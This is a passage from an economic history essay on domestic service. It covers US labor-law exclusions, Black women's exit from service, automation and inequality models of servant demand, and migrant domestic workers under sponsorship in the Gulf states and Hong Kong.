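Historians disagree about how far this was the purpose. Southern Democrats were powerful in Congress, and their states depended on cheap Black labor in fields and kitchens. But Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau also asked Congress to leave farm and domestic workers out of Social Security, arguing that payroll taxes would be hard to collect from so many small employers. Domestic workers had few allies elsewhere. Middle-class women who had campaigned for laws on factory hours were divided about regulating work in their own homes,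 and many preferred training schemes and voluntary contracts.

The federal minimum wage would have made a large difference to servants' pay if it had covered them. Full-time female servants earned an average of $7.22 a week in cash in 1939, and the median servant worked about 48 hours a week the following spring. That is about 15 cents an hour, half the federal minimum of 30 cents that took effect in October 1939, though perhaps a third of servants also received board and lodging. In 1940 a quarter of servants worked 60 hours or more a week, compared with 8% of all employed women. Stigler thought the gap in hours had widened partly because labor laws shortened the week in other jobs. The laws of the 1930s improved other jobs that servants could take but did not improve conditions in domestic service.

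Congress was slow to cover domestic workers. It brought those who were regularly employed into Social Security from 1951 and relaxed the conditions in 1954. In 1974 it extended the minimum wage to domestic workers, except casual babysitters and companions of old or sick people. The National Labor Relations Act still excludes domestic workers. By 1974 most of the women hurt by the original exclusions were no longer servants.

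### How Black women left

Black women's shift away from domestic service began slowly in the 1940s. Stigler reports that 60% of 1.5 million employed Black women were in domestic service in 1940, and 42% of 1.9 million Black women in the labor force in 1950. Their number in service fell from about 900,000 to 800,000, while the total number of servants fell by nearly 600,000, so most of those who left must have been white. Over the same decade, the number of Black women in all other kinds of work nearly doubled, from 600,000 to 1.1 million. The shift therefore began largely with young women who never became servants, while many older women stayed.

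Outside the South, Black women's pay and occupations began to catch up with white women's before 1960. In the South there was no noticeable improvement until after 1960, but then change was fast. By 1988 only 3% of employed Black women did domestic or farm work, and office work was the most common kind of job among employed Black women.

Black women earned 40% as much per hour as white women in 1940 and around 90% as much in the 1980s. This slightly overstates the gain because the 1940 figure excludes the meals and lodging that many servants received. Compared with white women of similar education, age and family circumstances, Black women earned about half as much in 1940, 65% as much in 1960 and at least 90% as much in the 1980s. The United States Commission on Civil Rights attributes almost half of the relative gain between 1940 and 1980 to better occupations. *The Economic Progress of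 Black Women, 1940-1980* (Cunningham and Zalokar, 1992) also links the gain to factory and clerical jobs that few Black women had held before 1960.

Researchers disagree about how much schooling contributed to Black women's progress. The commission found that changes in their measured characteristics, including education, explained very little of it, and concluded that a decline in discrimination was a major cause. *From Servants to Secretaries* (2000) attributes more of the move into clerical work to education, but still less than half. Both studies infer the effect of discrimination partly from what their other variables don't explain, and that remainder could include improvements in the quality of Black schools, which years of schooling don't measure. Southern textile mills are better evidence of discrimination, because they had employed almost no Black women although the work required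 little education, so poor schooling cannot have been what kept Black women out.

The timing of the gains in the South suggests that the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned racial discrimination in employment, caused them. The gains in the North came before the law, and wartime labor shortages and migration from the South probably contributed to them. In both regions the women had long wanted other work, and they got it because employers began to hire them.

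### Better jobs or better machines

Household appliances are the obvious rival explanation. Americans bought about 3,000 washing machines in 1909, 500,000 in 1919 and 1.4 million in 1939. The wholesale price of a standard model fell from about $80 in 1926 to $30 in 1939, and that of a vacuum cleaner fell from $18 to $10. Other improvements spread more slowly, and in 1940 more than a third of American homes still cooked with coal or wood.

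Machines should have mattered most in laundry, and private laundry employment did fall. Stigler's series has 298,000 private launderers and laundresses in 1900, 528,000 in 1910 and only 207,000 in 1940. Per 1,000 families, the number fell from about 19 to 6 over the forty years, which accounts for more than a third of the total decline in servants. Washing machines can't explain the whole drop, because commercial laundries doubled their workforce between 1909 and 1939. Cooking also moved out of the home. Commercial bakeries used 15% of the country's wheat flour in 1899 and 43% in 1939, and the number of cases of canned vegetables per person rose fivefold.

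The timing of the decline fits poorly with a theory based mainly on appliances. The ratio of servants to families fell most steeply, at least in the recorded figures, between 1910 and 1920, when few homes had an electric washer. It barely changed over the next twenty years, when Americans bought millions of washers. Early machines could still have reduced the demand for servants, since the families who bought them were often the ones with servants. But some of these families bought machines because they could not find a maid. A 1920 advertisement in a Toronto newspaper promised readers with a servant problem that "we will solve it for you with an electric clothes washer". Sager argues that in Canada the shortage of willing servants came first and the technology followed.

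Pay helps to separate the causes, as it did for Victorian Britain. Servants' pay should fall relative to other workers' if families want fewer servants, and rise if women find better jobs. From 1899 to 1939, servants' wages grew by about 130% and manufacturing workers' by about 175%, although the early data are poor. Servants' slower wage growth suggests that demand for them weakened before 1940, as laundry and cooking left the home. It may also reflect the growing share of Black women among servants, since they had the fewest alternatives and the lowest pay.

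After 1940 the pattern reversed. Full-time servants' earnings rose by 165% in ten years, compared with 132% for all workers, while the number of servants fell by 28%. These figures seem to show that other industries were already competing strongly for workers, because employers don't usually pay more for workers they no longer want. Stigler, however, concluded from them that such competition was not yet a strong force. Between 1939 and 1950 the cost of a servant rose about 16% relative to the average family's income. By Stigler's estimate of how strongly employers respond to wages, that would have cut the number of servants per family by nearly 30%, but it fell by 43%. More equal incomes probably explain some of the difference, because the richest families' incomes had fallen relative to the average since 1929.

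Machines are even less able to explain the decline after 1950. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners became common in the 1950s, yet the number of servants per household changed little that decade. It fell by nearly half in the 1960s and by more than half in the 1970s, when southern offices and factories were opening to Black women. Appliances and commercial laundries probably did much to reduce service before 1940, and they made it easier for families to manage without servants afterward. But most of the later decline seems to have happened because women could get better jobs, including jobs that employers had long refused to give Black women.

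## The United States since 1980: household service grows again with inequality

By 1980 domestic service in the United States had shrunk to about seven workers per 1,000 households, and it has since grown to about 17. Several economists and sociologists attribute the recovery to wider gaps in income, which let well-off families buy other people's time for less than their own is worth. The evidence is fairly good for personal service in general but weaker for domestic service, because most of the growth there is in home care for old and disabled people, and public money pays for much of that.

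### Where the growth is

The Economic Policy Institute's *Domestic workers' pay and working conditions in the South* estimates that there were 2.3 million domestic workers, based on surveys from 2022 to 2024. The institute, a think tank that studies low-paid work, counted 2.2 million in 2019 and broke that figure down by occupation. The last column below assumes 129 million households.

| Occupation | Workers | Per 1,000 households |
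|---|---|---|
| House cleaners | 344,000 | 2.7 |
| Nannies | 226,000 | 1.8 |
| Providers of child care in their own homes | 276,000 | 2.1 |
| Home care aides not employed by an agency | 141,000 | 1.1 |
| Home care aides employed by an agency | 1,258,000 | 9.8 |
| Total | 2,245,000 | 17.5 |

House cleaners, nannies and aides who work without an agency are the closest equivalent to the servants of earlier censuses. Together they number between five and six per 1,000 households, slightly fewer than the total in 1980. By these figures, household servants have not returned, and most of the growth has been in aides employed by agencies.

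The true number of cleaners and nannies is certainly higher, because many families pay in cash and surveys miss many immigrants. Shierholz's *Low wages and scant benefits* (2013), an earlier count by the same institute, counted maids only if they worked in the "private household" industry, so it left out the staff of cleaning companies. Later counts probably miss many of these workers too. Even if the true number of cleaners were three times the official one, the difference would be only about five workers per 1,000 households.

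Home care has grown much faster than cleaning or childcare. The sociologist Ruth Milkman reports in *How exceptional is the USA?* (2025) that the number of aides working in people's homes rose from 1.4 million in 2014 to more than 2.9 million in 2023. Her 2023 figure exceeds the Economic Policy Institute's total for all domestic workers, so the two sources must cover different jobs. Adding Milkman's figure to the institute's counts of cleaners, nannies and childcare providers gives about 29 domestic workers per 1,000 households, less than a third of the 94 in 1900. The country would need about 12 million domestic workers to match the 1900 rate.

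Many home care recipients are not rich. Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes, pays for a substantial part of this care, and families with savings usually have to spend them before they qualify. Demand has grown because the population is aging and more old people want to stay out of nursing homes. An aide whom Medicaid pays to help a poor widow wash is doing personal service, but this arrangement is very different from an economy in which owners of wealth hire everyone else.

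### Machine, servant or family member

In *Automation and the fall and rise of the servant economy*, Krenz and Strulik (2025) attribute both the decline of servants and their return to automation. Their model covers the American economy from 1900 to 2020, with high-skilled and low-skilled households. Each household has tasks that its own members, a machine or a servant can do, and it chooses the cheapest option.

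In a simplified version with hypothetical numbers, a high-skilled family's tasks lie along a line from 0 to 1, from the easiest to hand over, such as laundry, to the hardest, such as comforting a child. Each task takes a family member one hour. A servant needs s(i) hours for task i, including time spent explaining and correcting the work, and earns w_S an hour. A machine does the task at a cost of p × m(i), where p is the price of machines and m(i) is the amount of machine work the task needs. An hour of the family's time is worth w_H, the wage a family member could have earned instead.

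The machine is cheaper than the servant when p × m(i) is less than w_S × s(i), which is the same as

m(i) / s(i) < w_S / p

Tasks further along the line get harder for machines faster than they get harder for servants, so the left side rises until the condition fails. That point is the lower threshold, and it depends on the servant's wage relative to the price of machines. The servant is cheaper than the family when w_S × s(i) is less than w_H, or

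s(i) < w_H / w_S

The upper threshold is the point where this condition fails, and it depends on the ratio of the high-skilled wage to the servant's wage. Machines do the tasks below the lower threshold, servants do those between the two thresholds, and family members do those above the upper one.

If s(i) = 1 + 4i and m(i) / s(i) = 10i, the lower threshold is w_S / 10p and the upper threshold is (w_H / w_S − 1) / 4.

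| Situation | p | Servant's wage | Family's wage | Machines do | Servants do | Family does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive machines | $5.00 | $15.00 | $60 | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| Cheap machines | $2.50 | $15.00 | $60 | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Cheap machines, higher pay at the top | $2.50 | $15.00 | $72 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Cheap machines, lower pay at the bottom | $2.50 | $12.50 | $60 | 50% | 45% | 5% |

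In the last two rows the family earns 4.8 times as much as the servant, up from four times. Servants gain more work when their own pay falls than when the family's pay rises, because cheaper servants also replace machines in some tasks. Low-skilled families never hire a servant in this example, because their own time is worth no more than a servant's wage and a servant takes at least as long to do the work.

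Krenz and Strulik also assume that people dislike servant work more than factory work, so employers must pay extra to attract servants. If a factory paid $12.50 an hour and workers wanted a fifth more to enter service, a servant would cost $15. Without this added dislike, the family in the second row would move to the fourth row and give servants three times as many tasks.

This assumption fits what Maine's employers reported in 1908 and what young women did in Ontario, but it fits current pay poorly. Milkman cites an estimate that American domestic workers' median hourly pay is 25% lower than that of workers with similar education and backgrounds in other occupations. Some people may like domestic work more than the model assumes, perhaps because they can choose their hours. But disliking the work raises a servant's wage only if she can afford to refuse it, and many others probably accept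 low pay because they have few alternatives.

### How well automation explains the history

Krenz and Strulik calibrate their model by choosing numbers that make it reproduce known data. In their account, better household machines caused the decline in servants between 1900 and 1960, as between the first and second rows of the table. After 1960, automation in firms raised the pay of high-skilled workers relative to low-skilled ones and brought servants back, roughly as in the third row.

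Americans divided their time between paid work and housework in almost the same way in 1960 as in 1900. On their own, washing machines and vacuum cleaners should have cut the hours families spent on housework, since most families had no servants for the machines to replace. Krenz and Strulik explain this by adding new household tasks to their model. For example, a family that gets a washing machine may start washing its shirts after every wear. This is plausible, but new tasks are hard to count, so adding them makes the model easier to fit to the data and harder to refute.

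A bigger problem is that the model's dates don't match the census. The number of private household workers fell by two-thirds between 1960 and 1980, the first twenty years of what the model treats as the return. Milkman puts the rebound in the 1980s, after a long period of falling inequality that ended in the mid-1970s, which fits the census much better. The model also leaves out a major cause of the decline, which is that employers who had refused to hire Black women for jobs they could do stopped refusing. Workers in the model differ only in which of two skill levels they have, so it can't represent either the refusal or the change.

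The link between inequality and service is more convincing than the dates. Krenz and Strulik studied metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2020 and found support for both steps in their argument, that automation increases inequality and that inequality increases domestic service. Their data start 25 years after the recovery began, so they cannot be used to test whether appliances caused the earlier decline. Areas where firms automate may also attract more immigrants or have more working women, which would affect domestic service in other ways.

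If inequality still had the effect it had in 1940, household service should have grown more since 1980 than it did. At Stigler's rate of about five more servants per 1,000 families for each extra percentage point of income going to the top 1%, a two-point rise in that share would account for the whole increase, including the agency aides. Most estimates put the rise in the top 1%'s pre-tax share above two points. Rich households probably hire fewer servants with their extra income now because they can use machines, restaurants and ready-made food instead.

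The model's employers are also busy people with high wages, who hire a cleaner because they earn more in an hour of work than an hour of cleaning costs. An owner who lives on dividends while machines do the office work would lose no wages by doing housework. Such an owner may still hire help, since rich people can value an hour of leisure at far more than a servant's wage, but the recent American evidence is mostly about people who are short of time.

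### What high earners buy

The best evidence that spending by high earners creates low-paid jobs covers a much wider range of services than domestic work. Mazzolari and Ragusa (2013), in *Spillovers from High-Skill Consumption to Low-Skill Labor Markets*, studied services that replace work people could do for themselves, including restaurant meals, repairs, cleaning, childcare and personal care. In 2004, households headed by someone who had not finished high school devoted 4.5% of their spending to these services, compared with 11% for households headed by someone with a postgraduate education. In 2005, these services employed a quarter of the lowest-paid tenth of workers and 1.6% of the highest-paid tenth.

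Mazzolari and Ragusa compared 242 metropolitan areas to see whether these services grew faster between 1980 and 2005 where the best-paid tenth of workers took a rising share of all wages. A simple comparison could be misleading because the top share also rises when pay at the bottom falls, which makes services cheaper. So they predicted each city's top pay from the occupations its best-paid workers had in 1980 and how much wages in those occupations later rose elsewhere. For instance, if bankers' pay rose sharply across the country, a city that already had many bankers would have a higher predicted top share for reasons unrelated to its cleaners' wages.

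A rise of four percentage points in the top tenth's share led to about 8% more hours of work in these services, or 16% after also adjusting for region and the city's starting conditions. The effect was clear for workers without a college degree. The effect on other local services, such as shops and health care, was much smaller and could have been due to chance, so the result does not just reflect rich cities buying more of everything.

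Pay moved in the same direction. Among the lowest-paid workers without a degree, a four-point rise in the top share came with 0.4% higher hourly wages in these services and 1.2% lower wages in other work. If a larger supply of workers had been the main cause, pay in these services should have fallen relative to pay in other jobs.

Mazzolari and Ragusa calculate that this channel explains about a third of the growth in these jobs in the 1990s among workers without a degree. Given the margin of error in their figures, the true share could be anywhere from zero to nearly three-quarters. The share is smaller for the 1980s, when inequality at the top grew much less. They put it at a tenth, but the numbers they multiply come to about 6%.

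So the effect is probably real but moderate. The share of workers without a degree who had jobs in these services rose from 10.1% in 1980 to 13.1% in 2000, and many of the new jobs were in restaurants and repair shops. High earners created more work for people with little education, but few of those workers took jobs similar to a maid's.

Data on housework also link inequality to household service. *Income Inequality and Household Labor* (2017) used time diaries to compare women's housework across local labor markets. Well-educated and high-income women did less housework than poorer women everywhere, and the difference was greater in more unequal areas. The study's spending surveys from 2003 to 2013 suggest that hired help was the reason, because the gap between rich and poor women in paying for it was also wider in those areas.

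### Wealth work and apps

Brookings' *Who's employed by the lifestyles of the rich and famous?* uses the term "wealth work", borrowed from the journalist Chris Rugaber and the economist David Autor, for jobs that serve the personal needs of the well-off. It lists 12 such occupations with about three million workers, including 280,000 fitness trainers, 103,000 massage therapists and a million housekeepers. These occupations make up 3% of employment in the 20 richest metropolitan areas and 2% in the others. They also cluster in resorts such as Hilton Head, South Carolina.

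Three million overstates the number of people serving the rich. Brookings counts about three times as many housekeepers as the Economic Policy Institute counts house cleaners, and most of the additional housekeepers presumably clean hotels and hospitals. The list also includes financial advisers, who are not really servants. Even if the three million figure is taken at face value, bringing the rest of the country up to the level of its richest cities would add only one job in a hundred.

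Apps have made it easier to hire people for very small jobs. A family that would never employ a driver can pay one for twenty minutes through DoorDash, or hire someone through TaskRabbit to assemble a bookcase. In the simplified model, an app reduces the time a household spends finding and supervising a worker, so it is worth hiring out more tasks even if wages stay the same. Krenz and Strulik use their model to examine how this gig economy affects the way households divide their tasks. Care is harder to organize through apps. Milkman reports that a growing minority of families find home care aides through platforms such as Care.com, but most still rely on people they know.

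App-based service needs few workers per customer. If 1,000 households each ordered one meal a week, and each courier delivered two meals an hour for 30 hours a week, 17 couriers could serve them all. That is about as many workers as the whole domestic sector now employs per 1,000 households. If every household ordered daily, they would need 117 couriers, more than the number of servants per 1,000 households in 1900. Delivery could therefore employ many people, but a courier who spends two minutes at each door has a very different relationship with the customer than a cook in the kitchen does. A delivery robot could also replace the courier without most customers minding.

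These jobs offer poor pay and little security. Brookings says that platforms move most of the work into insecure, non-contractual arrangements with few or no benefits. Brookings could not separate out the people who find such work through apps, so official figures on domestic service may miss part of the growth. Missing these workers matters more for errands and odd jobs than for full-time household employment.

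### Immigration and women's jobs

Immigrants make up a third of American domestic workers, about twice their share of other workers. Immigration helps explain why household service is cheap. Mazzolari and Ragusa cite research by Patricia Cortes showing that it lowered the price of services that employ many immigrants. But it does not easily explain the difference between the United States and other rich countries, because only 15% of US residents were born abroad, compared with 20% in Germany, 22% in Canada and 31% in Switzerland.

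Milkman argues that high inequality and meager public provision for care also set the country apart. She has made the argument about inequality since writing about it with Ellen Reese and Benita Roth in 1998. Like Stigler, she reasons that inequality produces both people who hire domestic workers and people who take the jobs. She cites Merita Jokela's study of 74 countries, in which income inequality was the strongest predictor of domestic workers' share of the labor force. The share of migrants was a weaker predictor, and the share of old people made no significant difference once Jokela controlled for other factors.

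The United States may be less exceptional than Milkman suggests, at least in numbers. Its 2.3 million domestic workers are about 1.4% of all American workers, compared with about 1% of employees in Europe and Central Asia, according to the ILO. Immigration could also matter more than the total number of immigrants suggests. About 3% of people in the United States were unauthorized immigrants in 2017, roughly three times the European share, and people without legal status have fewer other job options.

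Evidence from American cities on the role of immigration is mixed. Duffy's *Driven by Inequalities* (2020) found that domestic work was more common in cities with more inequality, more immigrants and larger racial minorities. In one of Mazzolari and Ragusa's simpler comparisons, household services grew faster where low-skilled immigration did. When they used predicted top pay instead, the effect of immigration shrank and became too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Pay in southern states shows no simple pattern either. In Florida, more than half of domestic workers are immigrants and median pay is $22,723 a year, while in Alabama fewer than 5% are immigrants and the median is $16,211.

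Women's employment may explain more of the growth in household services than inequality does. In the same analysis by Mazzolari and Ragusa, each extra percentage point of women's labor force participation came with about 1.4% more hours in household services, and each extra point in the top tenth's share of wages came with 2.5% more. Between 1980 and 2000, women's participation rose by about eight points, while the top tenth's share rose by only 3.4. Multiplying these out gives growth of about 11% from women's employment and between 8 and 9% from inequality.

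Duffy found little connection between women's employment and domestic work. The two results are compatible if working mothers mostly buy restaurant meals and other services outside the home. Cohen (1998) found that, other things being equal, families in which the wife had more income and a higher-status job spent more on housekeeping and a larger part of their food budget on meals out.

Cheap household service may also enable more women to take paid work. The Economic Policy Institute cites a 2024 study by East and Velasquez, who found that tougher immigration enforcement reduced the hours undocumented immigrants worked in household services. US-born, college-educated mothers of young children then did less paid work too. Some of them had been able to work because they could afford childcare.

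Rising inequality among women makes the two explanations even harder to separate. Between 1979 and 2017, real hourly earnings rose by 59% for white women at the 90th percentile and fell by 3% for Black women and 8% for Latina women at the 10th percentile. With an hour's earnings, a highly paid white woman could therefore buy about 64% more of a low-paid Black woman's time than in 1979, and about 73% more of a low-paid Latina woman's. If every woman's pay had risen equally, more women would have had jobs, but few could have afforded to hire another woman for long.

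Inequality therefore seems to explain the growth in household help better than immigration does, and about as well as women's employment does. Aging and public spending play a larger part in home care, so domestic service could keep growing even if incomes became more equal.

### Pay at the bottom and the top

The median American domestic worker earned $20,926 a year in 2023 dollars, 44% of what other workers earned, according to Economic Policy Institute data. Part of the gap comes from short hours, but even domestic workers employed full-time all year made less than half of the $52,112 typical for all full-time workers in 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Domestic Workers in the United States*.

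A couple who both earned that typical wage would have had more than four times the income of a full-time domestic worker. In 1939 the average American family's income was about 5.3 times a servant's cash wage, and there were about 60 servants per 1,000 families. Servants are only somewhat less affordable for such a couple than they were for the average family in 1939, yet far fewer households employ one. Low pay makes household service possible, but families with appliances who can order dinner may not want much of it.

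The job market for domestic workers has recently been poor. The National Domestic Workers Alliance (2026), an advocacy group, surveyed 577 Spanish-speaking subscribers to its La Alianza service in February. Only 70% had done any paid domestic work in the previous three months, and 60% of the rest had held no job of any kind. Subscribers who replied may not be typical, and some of those who left domestic work had found other jobs, most often cleaning offices. The alliance's *Domestic Worker Job Loss Report* (2026) found that job losses had risen over the past year among cleaners, nannies and home care workers, whatever their immigration status. Employers were probably also cutting back, because if immigration enforcement had only frightened some workers away, those who remained should have found work more easily.

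Private staff in very rich households have much better conditions. Specialist agencies in New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles supply butlers, chauffeurs, chefs and personal assistants, most of them white and born in the United States. Milkman describes their numbers as growing but still modest, though no systematic data exist. By all accounts they earn good pay and live in comfortable quarters, but many are on call day and night and must travel with the family. A skilled chef who dislikes these terms can go back to a restaurant, so even a billionaire has a reason to pay well. If machines ran the restaurants, the chef would have less bargaining power.

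## The Gulf states and Hong Kong: servants hired from poorer countries

In Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, about one worker in four is a domestic worker, three times the share that would count as a mass return of service elsewhere. Both countries are oil monarchies, and their citizens are the closest living example of people who get much of their income from something other than their own work. Hardly any of these citizens are servants. The servants come from poorer countries such as India, the Philippines and Nepal. Hong Kong also hires its servants from abroad, but it has no oil, and the employers are mostly busy working people.

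### Counting servants in the Gulf

Kuwait's statistics bureau counted 782,000 domestic workers in the middle of 2026, about 1% more than six months earlier, according to Al-Anba's *782 ألفا إجمالي العمالة المنزلية في الكويت* (2026). The same bureau's data put the whole labor market at 3.044 million people, only 431,385 of them Kuwaiti, according to *3 044 ملايين شخص في سوق العمل الكويتي بنهاية يونيو 2026* (إبراهيم, 2026). GPA's *[Kuwait] Public-private employment divide persists* (2026) reports a higher count from Kuwait's civil registry for the same date, 883,308 domestic workers. Domestic workers make up 26% of the workforce by the bureau's figures and 27% by the registry's.

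Saudi Arabia had 3.83 million domestic workers at the end of 2023, 24% of everyone employed, according to official figures in GLMM's *Saudi Arabia*. Saudi Gazette's *234000 domestic workers joined Saudi employment market in a year* (2025) gives 3.97 million for autumn 2024. The share has probably fallen since then to a little over a fifth, unless the number of female domestic workers grew very fast. The number of male domestic workers was still 2.73 million in September 2025, according to CEIC's *Saudi Arabia Employment*, while total employment reached 19 million by the end of that year, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

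The number of servants per household can only be estimated. The Saudi statistics authority, GASTAT, counted 9.8 million Saudi women and girls in 2024, so there are probably between 19 and 20 million citizens. The average Saudi household has five people, according to EnterpriseAM's *Over 70% of the population is under 35, 2024 family survey shows*. There are therefore about 3.9 million Saudi households, with about one domestic worker each. Kuwait had 1.57 million citizens in early 2025, according to The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait's population sharply declined to 4.8 million in 2025* (2025), so it has about one domestic worker for every two citizens. If Kuwaiti households are the same size as Saudi ones, they have two or three domestic workers each on average. By comparison, Britain had one servant for every five families in 1901.

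These ratios are somewhat too high because some domestic workers serve foreign families, and some sponsors illegally sell domestic visas to people who then work elsewhere. But even if a third of the registered workers did other work, Saudi Arabia would still have more than three times as many servants per family as Edwardian Britain.

Service on this scale is recent. *Foreign domestic workers in Kuwait* (Shah, Shah and colleagues, 2002) reports that 13% of Kuwaiti households had a foreign domestic worker in the late 1970s and 87% did by 1999. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners were on sale throughout those twenty years, so appliances evidently don't stop families from hiring servants when servants are cheap. Kuwaiti families with domestic workers also had more children than those without.

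Nearly half of Saudi Arabia's domestic workers are drivers. GLMM's *Non-Saudi domestic workers by sex and main group of household occupations* lists 1.79 million drivers in the spring of 2023, about the same number of servants and cleaners, but only 61,000 cooks and fewer than 5,000 private teachers and nannies. Saudi women had been allowed to drive for almost five years by then, so the old ban cannot be the only reason for keeping a driver. Self-driving cars could do most of this work. If families replaced their drivers with these cars and hired nobody else, the country would lose nearly half of its domestic jobs but still have about one servant for every two families.

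### How oil income reaches citizens

Gulf governments own the oil, sell most of it abroad and spend much of the money on their citizens. Kuwaitis get free schooling and health care, cheap electricity and fuel, and housing support, and they pay no income tax on their wages. Another large part of the money reaches them as government salaries. In June 2026 the public sector employed 80% of working Kuwaitis, according to GPA's figures, while foreigners held 96% of private-sector jobs.

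A Kuwaiti who can get a government job has no reason to clean another family's house. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) notes that few citizens are willing to take low-paying jobs, because so many have public jobs or subsidies. All of the domestic workers in Kuwait's civil registry are foreigners, and the Saudi table also lists no citizens. This may partly reflect how officials register workers, since a citizen who looked after a neighbor's children would probably not be recorded as a domestic worker. But there cannot be many such citizens, given their other options.

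Saudi Arabia shares its oil income less generously, partly because it has about twelve times as many citizens. The government employed 41% of working Saudis at the end of 2023. Most of the others worked for private companies, which have to fill quotas of Saudi staff. Foreigners still do most private-sector work for much lower pay. Okaz reports average monthly wages of 11,103 riyals (about $2,960) for Saudis and 4,131 riyals for foreigners at the end of 2025.

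People in the Gulf, whose income comes largely from a resource, do hire servants in huge numbers, which supports one part of the argument about AI. But the state shares that income fairly widely among citizens, so they have a good alternative to service, and employers have to recruit from other countries. This undermines another part of the argument, because if a country shared the income from its machines in the same way, few of its own citizens would be servants.

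Saudi demand for servants also does not depend mainly on working mothers. At the end of 2023 only 1.58 million Saudi women had jobs, less than half the number of domestic workers. Many Saudi families must have hired drivers and maids without gaining a second salary. These families are therefore a better guide to what rich owners might do than the busy American professionals who hire cleaners to save time.

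### What a Saudi family pays

Figures on servants' pay are scarcer than counts of servants. The Philippines requires that its citizens earn at least $500 a month in domestic work abroad, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *Hong Kong raises minimum wage for foreign domestic workers*. That is 1,875 riyals, about a sixth of the average Saudi's wage. The average household in Saudi Arabia, including foreign households, had a disposable income of 11,839 riyals a month in 2023, about six times that minimum, as GASTAT's *Household Income and Consumption Expenditure Survey Publication 2023* reports.

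This ratio is surprisingly low. The American ratio in 1939 was only slightly lower, yet the United States had 60 servants per 1,000 families, while Saudi Arabia has around 1,000. If the Saudi wage ratio really is six, one servant per family takes about a sixth of the average family's income, whereas Americans in 1939 spent only about 1% of theirs on servants' wages.

The real difference is probably smaller. Many servants earn less than the Philippine minimum, which doesn't apply to other nationalities. In 2016, for example, Kuwait set the minimum wage for domestic workers at 60 dinars a month, around $200. At $250 a month, the Saudi ratio would be above twelve and the share of income spent on servants about 8%. Saudi citizens' households are also richer than the average household in the country. Even so, Saudi families appear to spend several times as large a share of their income on servants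 as Americans did. Large families and the custom of keeping a driver may account for some of this. Imitation may also contribute, since a family whose neighbors all have a maid may come to think of one as a necessity.

### How sponsorship ties a worker to one household

The Gulf states have traditionally admitted foreign workers under a system called *kafala*, Arabic for sponsorship. A Sri Lankan woman going to work for a family in Riyadh, for example, would have to complete several steps.

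The family first gets permission to bring in a domestic worker and pays a recruitment agency, often several months' worth of her wages. She may also owe money to a broker at home. Her entry visa names the head of the family as her sponsor. Once she arrives, he obtains her residence permit, and he later renews or cancels it. She can legally work only for him. If she walks out, he can report her as having absconded. She then has no right to stay, and the police may detain and deport her. Under the traditional rules, she also needs his written consent to move to another family. Without it, she can either renew her contract with him when it ends or go home.

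A maid in Edwardian Liverpool who disliked her mistress could look for another post, or a job in a shop, the same week. A Sri Lankan maid in Riyadh can only go back to whatever work she could find at home, and she would still have to repay the debt she took on to migrate. Brokers may take about a quarter of what migrants to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) earn in two years, according to a preliminary estimate in CDEP's *Unraveling the Market Structure Behind International Migration*.

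Employers have a reasonable argument for some restriction on changing jobs. A family that has paid thousands of riyals in agency fees loses most of that money if the worker leaves after a month for a neighbor who offers slightly more. But the family could protect itself without controlling whether she may stay in the country, for example by having the new employer refund part of the fee.

Recent reforms have done more for companies' employees than for servants. In 2021 Saudi Arabia began letting private-sector workers change jobs without their employer's consent, but it excluded domestic workers, who have been allowed to do so only in listed cases, such as after several months of unpaid wages. Saudi rules that took effect in 2024 limit domestic workers' working day to ten hours and guarantee them a weekly day off. Kuwait passed a law on domestic workers' hours and rest days in 2015 but kept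 sponsorship. Qatar went further in 2020, when it let domestic workers as well as other workers change jobs without consent and included domestic workers in a new minimum wage. Inspectors rarely enter private homes, so all these rights are hard to enforce.

### What happens to pay when workers can change employer

The best evidence comes from a UAE reform that applied to companies' workers. Until 2011, a migrant whose contract had expired needed the old employer's written permission before a new employer could take over the visa. The reform removed this requirement. *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (Naidu, Nyarko and Wang, 2016) uses payroll records to compare how workers' pay changed when their contracts expired before and after the reform.

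Earnings rose by about 10% among migrants already in the country, according to a summary by the research institute AGSI. More workers changed employer, but companies also kept more of their workers. Both were possible because fewer workers left the country. Before the reform, many workers went home when their employers would neither raise their pay nor let them move to another job.

Companies recruited fewer new migrants and paid them less. A recruit who can change employers when the contract ends is worth less to a company than one who has to stay or go home, so the company offers lower starting pay. The reform therefore helped people who already had jobs in the UAE partly at the expense of those who hoped to work there.

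The pay rise was small compared with the income gap between servants and employers. If Saudi domestic workers got the same 10%, a monthly wage of $500 would become $550, and the average Saudi would still earn more than five times as much. On this evidence, sponsorship lowers servants' wages somewhat, but poverty in their home countries lowers them much more. But the reform gave workers the right to leave only at the end of a contract, and a right to leave at any time might have raised pay further. Domestic workers could also gain more than company workers did, because they start with less freedom, or less, because they live in separate houses and cannot easily find out what others earn.

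Nepal offers another sign of how much poverty at home matters. Nearly 69,000 Nepalis do domestic work in Kuwait even though their government bans them from going there for it, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal* (2026), which attributes this to financial hardship. The ban seems to have pushed women toward informal and more dangerous routes. A larger country has more leverage. After the Philippines banned its workers from going to Kuwait in 2018, Kuwait hurried to get the ban lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

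### Hong Kong's live-in helpers

Hong Kong has more than 380,000 foreign domestic helpers, the official term for migrant domestic workers (陳, 2026, *勞福局短期內公布外傭最低工資檢討結果*). The city has about 2.7 million households, so there are roughly 140 helpers per 1,000 households, almost exactly the British ratio of 1921. Helpers make up about a tenth of the workforce.

Hong Kong sets a separate minimum wage for foreign domestic helpers. It rose to HK$5,220 (US$665) a month for contracts signed from October 3, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong lifts foreign domestic helper minimum wage by 2.35 pct* (2026). Employers must also provide food or pay at least HK$1,236 a month instead. The helpers' minimum wage is about a quarter of Hong Kong's median monthly earnings, which are around HK$20,000.

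Hong Kong's general minimum wage is HK$43.10 an hour, but it does not cover live-in domestic workers, according to Human Resources Online. At that rate, HK$5,220 would pay for 121 hours, or less than five hours a day in a 26-day working month. Many helpers work at least twice as long. They also get lodging, which is valuable in one of the world's most expensive cities, though in a small flat it may be only a bed in a child's room.

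Helpers have to live in their employers' homes, so they cannot switch to daily work as many British and American servants did. They must normally complete a two-year contract before changing employer, and if the contract ends early they usually have two weeks to leave Hong Kong. Years of work as a helper don't count toward permanent residence, a rule that the city's highest court upheld in 2013.

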